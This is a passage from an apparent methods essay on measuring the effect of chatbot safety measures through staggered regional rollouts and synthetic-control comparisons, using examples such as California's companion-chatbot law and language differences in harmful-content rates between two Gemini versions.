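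In month 2 the late group is a valid control, and the estimate of −2 is right. Between months 2 and 3 both groups fall by 2, so an analyst who uses the early group as the control for the late one finds no effect. If users instead learned to evade the filter and harm in the early group rose again, the same comparison would exaggerate the benefit. The valid comparison ends when the last group gets the filter, so a two-week rollout can't show whether the benefit lasts two months.

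OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* said that age prediction would reach the EU some weeks after other places, to account for regional requirements. EU users could serve as a comparison during those weeks, but OpenAI did not choose the order at random, and a few weeks may contain very few severe incidents.

Regions can also act as donors in an ordinary distributional synthetic control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains that California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and that similar laws in Oregon and Washington follow in January 2027. Only three such state laws are in force by September 2026, so someone evaluating the changes a company made to its chatbot for California would have up to 47 other states as donors. The smallest possible p-value would be 1/48, or 0.02, which no pool of rival AI companies could achieve. All the states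 would get the same model releases on the same day, and the company would count incidents the same way in each.

This design assumes that the company applies the safeguard only in California. A company may find it simpler to apply California's rules to the whole country, in which case the donors also receive the safety change and the estimate shrinks towards zero, as in the copying example. California's newer law may make companies more likely to do this, because it requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Users can also disguise their location, and small states may have so few severe incidents that their false effects are mostly noise. An outside evaluator would also need the company's incident figures for each state.

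Regions must also respond alike to everything else that changes on the platform. In the McGill tests of the two Gemini versions, the share of conversations that ended in harmful content rose from 57% to 77% in English but fell from 60% to 47% in French. If Google had added a filter for English-speaking Canada in the same week as the version change, a French-speaking region would have been a misleading donor, even though both regions used the same app.

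The most practical design for a serious harm is probably a staggered rollout over several months, in random order, across many regions with similar languages and laws. Everyone eventually gets the safeguard, and the random order prevents the company from starting where harm has just peaked. The last regions go without protection for longest, so the company should agree in advance on a level of harm at which it will extend the safeguard to everyone immediately.
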